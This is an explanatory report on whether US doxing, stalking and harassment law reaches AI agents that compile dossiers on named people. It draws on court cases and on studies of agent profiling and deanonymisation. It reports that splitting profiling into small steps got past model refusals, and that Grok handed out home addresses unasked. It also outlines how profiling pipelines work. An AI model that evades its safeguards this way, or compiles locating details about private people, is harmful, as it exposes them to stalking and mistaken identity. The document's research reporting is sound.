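# Do Doxing and Stalking Laws Cover AI Agents That Compile Dossiers on Named People?

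## What do dossier, doxing, stalking and harassment mean?

Doxing is disclosing information that identifies or locates a person, without that person's consent. Stalking is a course of conduct aimed at one person that causes fear or serious distress, or that a reasonable observer would expect to do so. The drafters of laws against both mostly had human offenders in mind. An AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, such as web searches, to complete a task, can now do part of the work that such offenders once had to do themselves. It can collect scattered facts about a named person into a single profile, or dossier. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) is one of the recent studies of the resulting privacy risks. In the United States, compiling published information is generally lawful, but compiling it to harass somebody can be part of a crime.

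Suppose a landlord, a reporter and a man whose former partner has moved away each tell an agent to "find out everything about this person." The subject of all three dossiers is the same woman. The agent runs the same searches each time and returns the same two pages, which don't show who requested them. They list her current and past addresses, her employer, an old divorce file and the evenings her running club meets.

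The law nevertheless treats the three differently. The landlord is screening a tenant, and federal law has specific rules for reports used for that purpose. The reporter is gathering news, which American law strongly protects. If the former partner means to frighten the woman, he may have taken the first step in a stalking offence. Even so, a federal agency would owe all three the same answer if they requested its files under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) that a requester's identity and particular purpose have no bearing on whether disclosure under the Act is warranted.

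### Four acts and three possible defendants

"Making a dossier" covers several acts that the law treats separately. Searching is looking for facts about the subject, and compiling is joining those facts into one profile. Handing over is giving the profile to the user who requested it, and publishing is making it available to the public. An agent usually does everything short of publishing within a few minutes of a single request. Publishing tends to remain a separate human decision, although an agent with access to a social media account could publish the profile too.

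Daniel Solove, a legal scholar, divides privacy problems along similar lines. TeachPrivacy's *Solove Taxonomy of Privacy* puts collecting information in one category and processing it, which includes combining data, in another. The Open Rights Group's summary, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, lists dissemination after both. Solove's dissemination includes handing information over as well as publishing it, but a lawsuit can treat the two very differently. The American privacy claim over publicity given to private facts generally requires that the defendant told the public at large, or so many people that the matter was bound to become public. A landlord who shows the dossier to a business partner has not done that. A law against posting somebody's address would likewise not cover a dossier that never leaves the former partner's laptop, though a stalking law might still cover what he does with it.

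Three parties could become defendants: the user, the operator (the person or firm that sets up and runs the agent), and the developer (the company that makes the underlying model). These are three different parties when, for example, a landlord uses a screening assistant that a small firm built on a large laboratory's model. If someone uses the laboratory's own chatbot, the laboratory is both developer and operator. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is both user and operator, and the developer probably doesn't know who they are.

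In law, an agent is somebody who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and whose acts can bind that principal. An AI agent is software, and calling it an "agent" does not by itself create that legal relationship.

### Public records and aggregation

Much of a dossier comes from public records, which are documents that a government body holds and anyone may inspect, such as property deeds and court files. In a footnote to the 1989 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a standard summary of American tort law that treats a date of birth as public but an income tax return as private, because the return is not open to inspection even though the government holds it.

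Aggregation means combining separately available facts about one person so that together they reveal more than they do separately. The woman's address shows where she lives, and a stranger who also has her running club's timetable, which isn't specific to her, can infer when she is likely to be out on the road after dark and which way she will walk home. In the passage that the Open Rights Group quotes, Solove makes the general point that analysis of the combined data can reveal facts that the person never expected anyone to learn when she gave out the separate pieces.

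In the 1989 case, the FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press organisation asked for the sheet of one man, Charles Medico, so far as it contained matters of public record. They argued that the events on it had already been public, so his privacy interest in the compilation was close to zero. The justices disagreed. They saw a "vast difference" between records that somebody might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The scattered records had what the government called "practical obscurity", meaning that nobody had hidden them but finding them all took more trouble than most people would go to.

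An agent removes much of that trouble, which makes the reasoning seem more relevant now than in 1989. The reasoning has limits, though, because the justices were deciding what a federal agency had to release, and they noted that privacy under the Freedom of Information Act is a different question from privacy under tort law or the Constitution. They recognised that a compilation can harm its subject, but did not forbid private persons to make one.

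### Doxing

The word "doxing" comes from "dropping dox", or documents, on somebody. *Doxing* (Douglas, 2016) explains that this was a form of revenge among outlaw hackers in the 1990s, who uncovered and revealed the identity of someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

People have used "doxing" to mean both uncovering personal information and revealing it. A "dox" can be the dossier itself, which a hacker may hold without showing it to anyone. Scholars differ on how much of the process the word covers. Molas (2024), in *Doxing*, a review of 17 academic papers, quotes one definition that begins with the "collection, aggregation and publication" of information and another that covers searching for information and publishing it. Other papers in the review mention only the release. Douglas likewise defines doxing as the intentional public release of personal information on the internet by a third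 party, and calls the collecting that comes before it "dossier building". Under the release-only definitions, an agent that compiles a profile and shows it to one user has not doxed anybody. The broader definitions that Molas quotes also include publication, so compiling alone would not meet them either.

Douglas also distinguishes three types of doxing by what the subject loses. Deanonymising doxing reveals who is behind a pseudonym. Targeting doxing discloses details that help others find or reach the person, such as a home address. Delegitimising doxing exposes intimate information that damages the person's credibility. A single dossier can do all three, but the obvious danger to the woman in the example is the disclosure of her address.

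Doxing can involve information that is true and already public. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, points out that the information is usually accurate, whether or not somebody obtained it lawfully. Doxing therefore differs from defamation, which requires a false statement that harms a reputation.

Doxing in the ordinary sense doesn't require malice either. People called it doxing when the magazine *Newsweek* claimed to have identified the creator of Bitcoin, and when the blog Gawker named a notorious user of the forum Reddit. Douglas, who discusses both cases, thinks such disclosures can be justified if they expose wrongdoing and reveal no more than is needed to do so. Most doxing laws require an intent to harm or harass, so an act that people online call doxing may well be lawful.

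### Stalking and harassment

Stalking laws target a pattern of behaviour, called a "course of conduct", more than any particular piece of information. The pattern consists of two or more acts that show a continuing purpose. Following somebody home every evening is the familiar case, but words can be enough. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and others that she should die. Colorado charged him under its stalking statute and relied on the messages alone. Apart from his own claims, it had no evidence that he had ever followed her.

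The federal stalking statute has separate requirements for intent and conduct, which are easy to confuse. As the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted it in a cyberstalking case, the offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to place the person under surveillance for one of those purposes. The offender must also use the mail, the internet or a similar facility for a course of conduct that puts the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or that causes, attempts to cause or could reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Foreseeable distress can therefore satisfy the conduct requirement, but the offender must actually have the required intent.

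American law has no single definition of harassment. A useful one is in the U.S. Code provisions that protect victims and witnesses in federal criminal cases. There, a single serious act can be harassment, and so can a course of conduct, if it targets a particular individual, causes that individual substantial emotional distress and "serves no legitimate purpose". A course of conduct is a series of acts over a period, "however short", that indicate a continuity of purpose.

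Under the same provisions, a court must presume that posting a protected victim's or witness's photograph or restricted personal information, such as a home address, online serves no legitimate purpose. The person who posted it can try to prove otherwise. The presumption does not apply to news reporting or to efforts to find the person after she has been reported missing to the police. If the woman had been a witness in a federal trial, the presumption would have applied to the former partner who posted her address but not to the reporter. The rule covers only victims, witnesses and their immediate families, which excludes most subjects of dossiers.

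### The ladder of mental states

The former partner's mental state, which lawyers also call *mens rea*, is what he wanted, knew or overlooked. Laws differ in the level of mental state they require. In the *Counterman* decision, Justice Elena Kagan defined the levels from intent, which she calls purpose, down to negligence. Strict liability ranks below negligence and requires no proof of any mental state.

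| Mental state | What it means | An example with a dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants the result. | A man has an agent find his former partner's new address because he wants her to be afraid when he appears there. |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not he wants it. | An investigator gives the dossier to a client who has explained that he will use it to terrify her. The investigator only wants the fee. |
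| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead. | A forum member has read other members' threats against a woman and posts her dossier in the same thread. |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of a substantial risk but should have noticed it. | A resident posts a dossier on a town official without reading the comments just above, which call for a visit to the official's house. |
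| Strict liability | The person's state of mind makes no difference. | Suppose a statute bans posting any judge's home address, with no excuse for ignorance. A blogger breaks it without knowing that the subject is a judge. |

The mental state that a law requires can decide a case. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find Counterman's messages threatening, which is in effect a negligence standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too low for a prosecution based on threats, and that the state must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. The justices wanted to avoid deterring lawful speech, and they accepted that this would make some dangerous speakers harder to convict. The ruling does not settle what a state must prove about someone who posts an accurate address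 without making a threat.

A footnote in the same opinion distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. A defendant may know what a message contains but not that others will find it threatening, which was the issue in Counterman's case. Or he may not know the contents at all, like a courier who delivers a sealed envelope with a threatening letter inside, in which case he cannot be liable for the threat. A user who forwards an agent's dossier without opening it somewhat resembles that courier, but the user ordered the dossier, and his reason for doing so may weaken the comparison.

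Kagan notes that prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking and usually have to infer it. AI agents may make such evidence a little more common, because users sometimes type their reasons into the request. But a user who only tells an agent to find out everything about a person hasn't given a reason.

### Crimes, civil claims and regulators

The same dossier can also lead to a criminal case or a civil claim. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a prison sentence. In a civil claim, the subject of the dossier sues, usually for money or an order to stop, and in the United States normally has to show only that her account is more likely true than not. In *Outfoxing Doxing*, a series on the case for criminal doxing laws, Sanford describes states that have taken each route. California has made doxing a misdemeanour.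 Montana lets victims of intimidation sue, and a court there awarded millions of dollars to Tanya Gersh, an estate agent, after the owner of a neo-Nazi website published her details and urged his readers to harass her. Kentucky allows both prosecution and civil claims.

One event can involve a crime by one person and a civil claim against another. Sanford recounts a New Hampshire case in which a man got a woman's work address through a website and killed her there. The woman's mother sued the website, but her claim for intrusion into her daughter's private affairs failed because anyone could see where the daughter worked.

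A regulator can act even if the subject doesn't go to court. The Federal Trade Commission in the United States, or a data protection authority in Europe, can investigate a company and seek an order that it change its practices, and in some cases a penalty. Regulators are therefore more likely to be interested in operators and developers than in a single user. The categories also sometimes overlap. Under the federal provisions on witnesses, a government lawyer can ask a judge for a civil order against harassment, and anyone who knowingly and intentionally violates it commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

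In most of these proceedings, whether compiling a dossier was lawful depends heavily on why somebody did it. That question was manageable when the person who wanted the dossier did the searching himself or hired an investigator whom a court could question about it. When the former partner uses an agent, he has the purpose but the agent does the compiling, and it is disputed whether a machine can have a purpose in the legal sense. The operator and the developer may not know the woman exists.

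## How much can an AI agent find out about a named person?

For a few dollars, an agent given little more than a name and an employer can assemble dozens of facts, most of them correct, about someone who is active online. A longer, more expensive run can turn up relationships, relatives and home addresses that the subject thought nobody could find. In the newest test, from December 2026, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues report in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that their agent matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. How much of this is new is less clear, because websites were selling personal profiles long before AI agents existed.

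### From a name to a profile

An agent rarely finds everything about the woman in one place, so it searches in rounds. It starts with her name and whatever else the user has supplied, such as her employer. The search returns far more than the agent can usefully read, so it judges each result from a short excerpt and opens only the promising pages. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* scores excerpts for relevance to the subject, for novelty and for the chance that the page will lead to more information. It then extracts facts from the pages it opened and uses them to decide what to search for next. For instance, a page that mentions her degree might lead to a search for her thesis.

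Namesakes are a constant problem, because one page about the wrong person can misdirect every later round of searching. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, describes a system that first sets up a reference record of the subject, with clues such as her occupation and city, and compares later finds with it. The system collects possible facts generously, then cleans them up. It merges entries that refer to the same person or institution under different names, deletes duplicates, and chooses between conflicting values, partly by counting the sources that support each one. If an old staff page still lists the woman at a former employer, the agent should catch the error at this stage. Without the clean-up, the share of fields in the finished profiles that contained contradictions rose from 18% to 42%, and the share of correct claims fell from 81%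 to 67%.

The finished profile can include facts that no source states. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between inferring an unstated attribute and gathering attributes that are already online. Gathering alone can turn up obscure details. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research tool, which runs many searches before it writes a report, found the name of somebody's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. People often use pets' names to answer the security questions that reset a password.

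*Profiling for Pennies* gives an example of inference from a volunteer's posts about food, which included times and places. Many came from cafés around the volunteer's workplace in one city, while the weekend posts came from another city. The agent worked out a weekly commute and the location of the family home from this pattern, and it estimated the volunteer's income from restaurant prices. The volunteer confirmed all of it, although none of the posts was sensitive by itself.

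### A test on thirty researchers

The main experiment in *Profiling for Pennies*, which appeared in May 2026, had 30 subjects, all first authors of papers at a computer science conference who had agreed by email to take part. The agent, IcebergExplorer, received only each person's full name and main affiliation. The researchers ran it with several language models and checked every fact by hand. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same task. The paper calls them "human experts" but gives no sign that they were trained investigators.

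| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Correct facts | Time per person | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Doctoral students (average) | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | – |

The agent's main advantage was quantity. With Gemini, it found six times as many facts as the students, for less than $3 a person, but it took slightly longer and made more mistakes. According to the paper's abstract, the agent is more than 90% accurate and finishes within ten minutes. In this experiment, only the GPT-4o version achieved both, and it also refused most often.

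The researchers counted facts by splitting information into the smallest pieces they could verify, and the largest categories were people's accomplishments and online accounts. A list of prizes and publications can therefore account for a good part of the total. The students also stopped after 18 minutes on average, so the experiment can't show what a more persistent person would have found.

Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, had a human analyst work on each profile until it seemed complete, which took 4.2 hours per subject. The analyst found 93% of the verifiable facts, and 95% of the analyst's claims were correct. Their automated system was faster, at 1.5 hours, but it found only 73% of the facts, and only 81% of its claims were correct. The test had only ten subjects, all consenting, whom the paper calls team members in one place and volunteers in another.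 It also excluded data brokers, leaked data and anything behind a paywall, so it probably understates what a less restricted agent could collect.

*Profiling for Pennies* chose academics partly because they leave unusually rich traces, such as staff pages and publication lists, so it ran a second study with 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of them correct. The fall from 101 facts to 68 is to be expected for people with less public careers. The rise in accuracy from 79% is harder to interpret, because this time the subjects rated the facts about themselves. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that had gone online without their consent. Being discreet on social media evidently offers limited protection if an employer or a university newsletter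 publishes personal details.

Ordinary commercial products did much worse than the purpose-built agent. Several models refused most requests without web access, but none refused once they could search. Their answers were often poor, and Meta AI's research mode produced 18 facts per person, fewer than 1% of them correct. Google's deep research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every time, yet the same model refused only 3% of the time as part of IcebergExplorer. The agent divided the job into small steps, such as scoring an excerpt or updating a list, which look much less like requests to profile somebody. A refusal by a consumer product is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model can't do the task.

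### Compared with professional investigators

The models in *Profiling for Pennies* date from 2025 or earlier. Paleka and colleagues tested an agent in late 2026 and asked harder questions, about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. Three experienced private investigators attempted the same questions. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that the study asked 88 questions about seven volunteers and that the investigators could use AI as well as their professional tools. After about four hours per case, the investigators scored 55% on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached 55% for $16 and, when it continued, 78% for $70.

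The contest covered only seven subjects, a small sample, and was confined to online research, whereas a real investigator can also telephone a neighbour or sit outside a house. But the former partner in the earlier example would have paid for online research first, and the agent was clearly better value for that.

The researchers also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. According to 爱范儿, these averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs to the end rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10. Four in five found at least one thing that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or somebody close to them. The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Most of the volunteers don't investigate people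 for a living, so the comparison on the 88 questions is better evidence of the saving.

Some of the findings explain the shock. The agent exposed one volunteer's affair by comparing the dates of their relationships. It worked out another's home address from the family's email domain. A third volunteer was surprised that it had found her father, since neither of them had ever mentioned the connection publicly. The paper says that the agent turns up affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses "occasionally", so these cases are not typical.

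One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details, including a different birth year and an invented girlfriend whom he thanked in a paper. The agent noted in its dossier that he seemed to be hiding his traces on purpose. Only the girlfriend had any effect, and checking that detail used an extra 5% of the agent's budget. *Profiling for Pennies* had tested a different defence, adding misleading instructions and invented data to the pages that the agent read, but these almost never worked.

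### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

An agent can also start from a pseudonymous account and work out who owns it, as in deanonymising doxing. Once it has connected a pseudonym to the woman, it can add everything she wrote under it to her profile. The posts may reveal a good deal even before anyone knows who wrote them. Du, Li and colleagues, in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that extracts sensitive personal attributes from activity on pseudonymous platforms.

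In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent could identify the person behind an anonymous account. Several of them also worked on the December study. To avoid exposing people who were really hiding, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then tried to identify each person from what remained. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. In nearly all other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

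These users had never tried to conceal who they were, and the researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses, about 7% of accounts in the experiment, should still carry over to real cases. Even if it does, the names would become less reliable. If the agent identified only 20% of more careful users correctly and still guessed wrongly for 7%, more than a quarter of the names it gave would belong to the wrong person.

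The same team tested the agent on one set of texts whose speakers really were unnamed, the partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists published by the AI company Anthropic. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. Nobody can fully verify those figures without asking the scientists.

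A further experiment compared a method based on language models with an older automated one at matching Hacker News accounts to a pool of LinkedIn profiles. With no more than one wrong match in a hundred, the language model method correctly matched 45% of the accounts, and an adaptation of a classic matching technique matched 0.1%. Daniel Paleka, who worked on both studies, told CyberScoop in *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that people can no longer rely on nobody spending hours or days finding out who they are.

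### What people-search sites already offered

The former partner would not have needed an AI agent to find an ordinary address. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), American cities used to deliver a phone book to each home with nearly everyone's number and address. People-search sites later put much the same information online, often with previous addresses and the names of relatives. These sites are data brokers that sell or show people's profiles, drawn largely from public records.

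Chatbots can pass this material on. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré, December 2025) describes a test in which the news site Futurism gave the free version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok immediately returned the correct current home address for ten of them. It gave an outdated address for seven, a correct work address for four, and somebody else's details for a dozen. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses, and it flatly refused only once.

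Dupré says Grok may only be sifting through existing databases. EPIC, an American privacy organisation that also tested whether other chatbots would refuse, likewise thinks in *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* that Grok's addresses came from data brokers. If so, Grok uncovered nothing new but made the search easier. That matters because people-search sites are cluttered and their listings are hard to disentangle, so some people searching on their own would give up.

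How much money an AI agent saves depends on what the user would otherwise have done. An agent that costs a few dollars or nothing saves little compared with buying a people-search report, but a great deal compared with hiring an investigator. Paleka and colleagues focus on the second comparison and argue that cost is what has always protected the average person's privacy online. A jealous acquaintance who would never have spent $2,200 on 30 hours of research might spend $100.

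The gain in speed is less consistent. Looking up a listing on a people-search site takes minutes, about as long as IcebergExplorer took. But the user can do something else while an agent reads for an hour, and nothing prevents the user from running it on fifty people. Language models "work fast and don't get bored", Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop.

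Agents differ more clearly from people-search sites in how widely they search and what they can infer. A broker's profile consists mostly of entries from records, whereas an agent can also read forum posts, newsletters and the text in the background of a photograph. It can then infer things that no record contains, such as a commute or an overlap between two relationships. Skilled investigators could already do this, and Lermen and colleagues say that a good investigator would also recognise the clues their models used to unmask people. With an agent, the user no longer needs that skill or the money to hire someone who has it.

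It is still unclear how much agents improve on people-search sites. *Profiling for Pennies* compared its agent with other AI products and with students, and Lin and colleagues left out broker sites. Agents also depend partly on brokers. The one in the December study could use paid data services as well as the open web.

### Errors and mistaken identity

Mistakes in a dossier can harm people other than its subject. When Grok returned the wrong person's details, it sometimes listed people with similar names and their supposed addresses. A man looking for his former partner could go to any of those addresses. An outdated address carries a similar risk, because someone else may live there now.

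Errors can also harm the subject. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false statements, and the GPT-4.1 version of the same agent averaged about 21. 爱范儿 reports that 97% of the volunteers in the December study found at least one mistake. In one harmless case, the agent took a Facebook account that a family had created for its cat to be a volunteer's sister. In another dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating his achievements, an accusation he said could end a career. The volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm.

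Unmasking can also identify the wrong person. The Hacker News experiment produced 25 wrong names, and outside a study, each person named might have been blamed for a stranger's posts.

These errors are hard to spot because most of the information around them is true. Suppose the landlord receives a dossier that correctly lists the woman's job, university and last three addresses. He has little reason to doubt the eviction listed next, even if it was a namesake's. He could check the sources, but Lin and colleagues found that direct source links covered only 46% of one of their reports, against a target of 95%. They conclude that automation moves human effort from collecting information to verifying it. A reporter would normally verify the eviction before publishing, but the landlord may just choose another applicant, and the woman might never learn that the dossier listed it.

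## Why is compiling published information usually lawful in the United States?

The United States has no general law against compiling published facts about a person. If the landlord's agent combines a property deed, a staff page and a list of race results into one profile of the woman, the landlord has normally done nothing unlawful. Some statutes restrict particular kinds of data or particular uses, such as tenant screening. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press against the government, would be an obstacle to a broader ban. Since 1975, the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly protected people who published accurate information they had obtained lawfully, though each time it has declined to rule that such publication is always protected.

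### From court records to databases

In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the accurate publication of information in court records open to the public. A Georgia television reporter covering the prosecution that followed the rape and death of a teenage girl asked to see the indictments, found her name in them and broadcast it. Georgia made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name, and her father sued for invasion of privacy. The Court ruled against him, saying that a state that wants to protect someone's privacy should keep the information out of public court records.

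That rule would cover the divorce file in the woman's dossier but not her running club's timetable, which didn't come from a court. The Supreme Court went further in *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979). Two West Virginia newspapers had named a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate, although a state law barred newspapers from naming juvenile defendants without a judge's approval. Their reporters had heard about the shooting on police radio and learned the name by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. The Court held that the state couldn't punish the newspapers, even though the name came from ordinary reporting rather than an official record. The law also did little to keep the boy anonymous, because it didn't cover broadcasters, and three radio stations had named him before the *Daily Mail* did.

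The harm to the person named was much clearer in *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989). A sheriff's department left a report in its pressroom that gave a rape victim's full name. A trainee reporter for a weekly newspaper copied the report, and the paper printed her name against its own policy. A man then telephoned the victim's mother and threatened to rape the victim again. The victim changed her phone number, moved house and sought police protection. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award.

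The majority reasoned that such publications should be protected because governments can usually guard sensitive information at its source, punishing people for repeating what is already public rarely achieves much, and fear of being sued would lead newspapers to leave out things that readers ought to know. The justices also objected that Florida's law covered only "mass communication". It would not have applied to someone who maliciously told the victim's neighbours and colleagues, though that might have hurt her just as much.

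In all three cases the press had obtained the information lawfully. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally recorded a telephone call between two teachers' union officials, and a radio host played the tape. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal group for journalists, reported that the justices ruled six to three for the media because the call was of public concern and the media had no part in the interception. But two of the six, in a concurring opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, stressed that the holding was narrow. One of the officials had talked about blowing off people's front porches, which made the call unusually important to the public. A user whose agent finds the woman's stolen medical notes on a hacking forum could hardly claim that the notes are as important to the public.

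Unlike the cases above, *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) involved a database. Data companies bought pharmacy records that showed what each doctor prescribed, and supplied reports based on them to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont restricted the sale and use of this data for marketing. It argued that the data was a commodity and not speech, and another federal court had already likened such data to an ordinary product. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it singled out marketers while leaving researchers and others free to use the same data.

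Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in the *Sorrell* opinion that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Read literally, that covers both compiling a dossier and sharing it. But Kennedy left open whether the data in that case might be an exception, because Vermont would have lost either way. Even Berin Szoka of TechFreedom, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision, noted that the justices had acknowledged the privacy problems that arise when technology makes personal information so easy to find and publish.

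### The Daily Mail test and strict scrutiny

Courts still apply the Daily Mail test, named after the 1979 case. If a publisher lawfully obtains true information about "a matter of public significance", the government may punish its publication only when it needs to do so to serve an interest "of the highest order". In *Florida Star*, the majority added that the punishment must be narrowly tailored to that interest.

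Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work. The government's burden is therefore almost the same under both tests, and a federal appeals court has treated them as one. They differ mainly in what triggers them. To invoke strict scrutiny, a speaker must show that the law targets certain content, but doesn't have to show that the published information mattered to the public.

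The difference could matter a lot for ordinary people's addresses. Both sides have argued about it in litigation over Daniel's Law, the name of several statutes that protect the home addresses of judges and police officers. In *Appellees' Joint Response Brief* (2025), Atlas Data Privacy Corp., which is suing data brokers on behalf of such officials, argues that the Daily Mail test governs privacy laws even if they target particular content. It adds that the New Jersey version hardly ever affects speech on a matter of public concern. If both points are right, the brokers get neither strict scrutiny nor much help from the Daily Mail test. In its own brief in a West Virginia case, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) replies that the Daily Mail cases exist to protect publishers, and that using them to weaken that protection contradicts their purpose.

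The running club's timetable does not seem to concern any public matter, whichever side is right about officials. The reporter can show a public concern more easily than the former partner can. In *Florida Star*, the majority asked whether the article as a whole dealt with something important, and a violent crime plainly qualified even if the victim's name did not. If the reporter is investigating, for example, whether the woman lives in the district that elected her to the council, her address is part of an important story. A dossier published without a story has no larger subject that could meet this test.

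### Four cases about addresses and identifiers

Lower courts have applied these principles to people who posted officials' personal details, sometimes with obvious hostility. William Sheehan ran a website that criticised the police in Washington State and published officers' home addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers. The legislature responded by making it unlawful to release such details about police, prison and court employees with intent to harm or intimidate. In *Sheehan v. Gregoire* (2003), a federal judge struck down the statute because publishing an address is not in itself a threat, and because the law would have punished some people for posting the same information that others could post legally, depending on their intent.

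*Brayshaw v. City of Tallahassee* (2010) concerned a Florida man who posted a complaint about a police officer, along with her home address and mobile number, on a site for rating police. Prosecutors charged him under a 1972 statute against maliciously publishing an officer's address to intimidate or hinder the officer. A federal judge held the statute invalid, again because it covered far more than real threats. According to the Reporters Committee, which quotes the decision, the judge also saw legitimate uses for an officer's details, including serving legal papers, researching officers' criminal histories and organising lawful pickets.

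The case closest to an agent's work is *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017). After California passed gun-control laws in 2016, a blogger known as Publius searched free public websites and compiled a "tyrant registry" of the home addresses and telephone numbers of 40 legislators who had voted for them. A state law let officials demand the removal of such information, and the legislature's lawyer used it to have the list taken down. A federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law against Publius while the case continued. The details were accurate and already public, and Publius had published them as a political protest in response to a new state database of people who bought ammunition. The judge also faulted the law for not distinguishing between revealing a private address and repeating one that anybody could find.

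Betty Ostergren, a privacy campaigner, wanted Virginia to stop putting land records online that contained people's Social Security numbers. To make her point, she copied some of the records, including those of state officials, and posted them on her own website with the numbers visible. Virginia then changed its law to prohibit this. In *Ostergren v. Cuccinelli* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the state could not apply the law to her, though it did not give everyone a right to post Social Security numbers. It reasoned that the numbers were part of her criticism, and that Virginia could not claim a supreme interest in hiding them while its own courthouses still made them available.

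These decisions help people who imitate Publius more than they help the former partner, because the details posted were mostly those of officials and the people who posted them were criticising the government. Three of the four rulings came from trial courts, and the one in the Publius case was preliminary. Such laws also sometimes survive a challenge. In 2025, New Jersey's highest court upheld the state's Daniel's Law in a case brought by a journalist, because officials must give notice before anyone becomes liable.

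Still, *Sheehan* and *Brayshaw* show that a statute requiring a bad motive can still be unconstitutional. Both laws required an intent to intimidate or something similar, and courts struck down both because they punished publication that was not itself a threat. A stalking law is easier to defend because it targets a course of conduct, though *Counterman* limits prosecutions when that conduct consists of words.

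### Why the woman would struggle to sue

Even without the First Amendment, the woman would find it hard to win a privacy claim over a dossier of published facts. The two torts, or civil wrongs, that come closest concern publishing and searching, not compiling as such. Public disclosure of private facts requires that the defendant publicized a private matter in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate interest in it. Intrusion upon seclusion requires an intentional and highly offensive intrusion into somebody's private affairs, but the intruder need not tell anyone what he learned.

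Both torts largely exclude what is already public. In *Cox*, the justices quoted a draft of the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, which said that a person is not liable for publicising facts in a public record or for examining the record. The New Hampshire claim over a murdered woman's work address failed for a similar reason. The website had also sold her Social Security number, and the court in that case thought that obtaining such a number without permission could be an intrusion, because people expect to keep it private even though they must give it to employers and banks.

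In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), New York's highest court, applying the law of the District of Columbia, held that merely gathering information about someone is not an invasion of privacy. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader alleged that General Motors set out to intimidate him after learning that he was about to publish a book on unsafe cars. He said its investigators questioned his acquaintances about his politics, religion and sex life, followed him in public and tapped his telephone. The court held that the interviews did not invade his privacy, because Nader had already let those acquaintances know whatever they told the investigators. It held that wiretapping did invade his privacy, and that following him in a bank closely enough to see how much money he withdrew might have.

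Reading web pages is more like the interviews than the wiretap. Facts that an agent infers are harder to classify, such as an affair it deduces from overlapping dates. Nobody had published the affair, so the usual answer that the information was already public does not fully apply. A user who publicized the affair might therefore face a claim for public disclosure. If he kept the dossier to himself, the publicity requirement would protect him from that claim, and the woman would have to persuade a court that drawing a conclusion from public pages was an intrusion.

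### The argument from aggregation

Critics say this body of law wrongly treats information as either secret or public. In the woman's case, the danger comes from combining facts that are harmless separately. A law that protects her only from the disclosure of secrets does not protect her from someone combining those facts.

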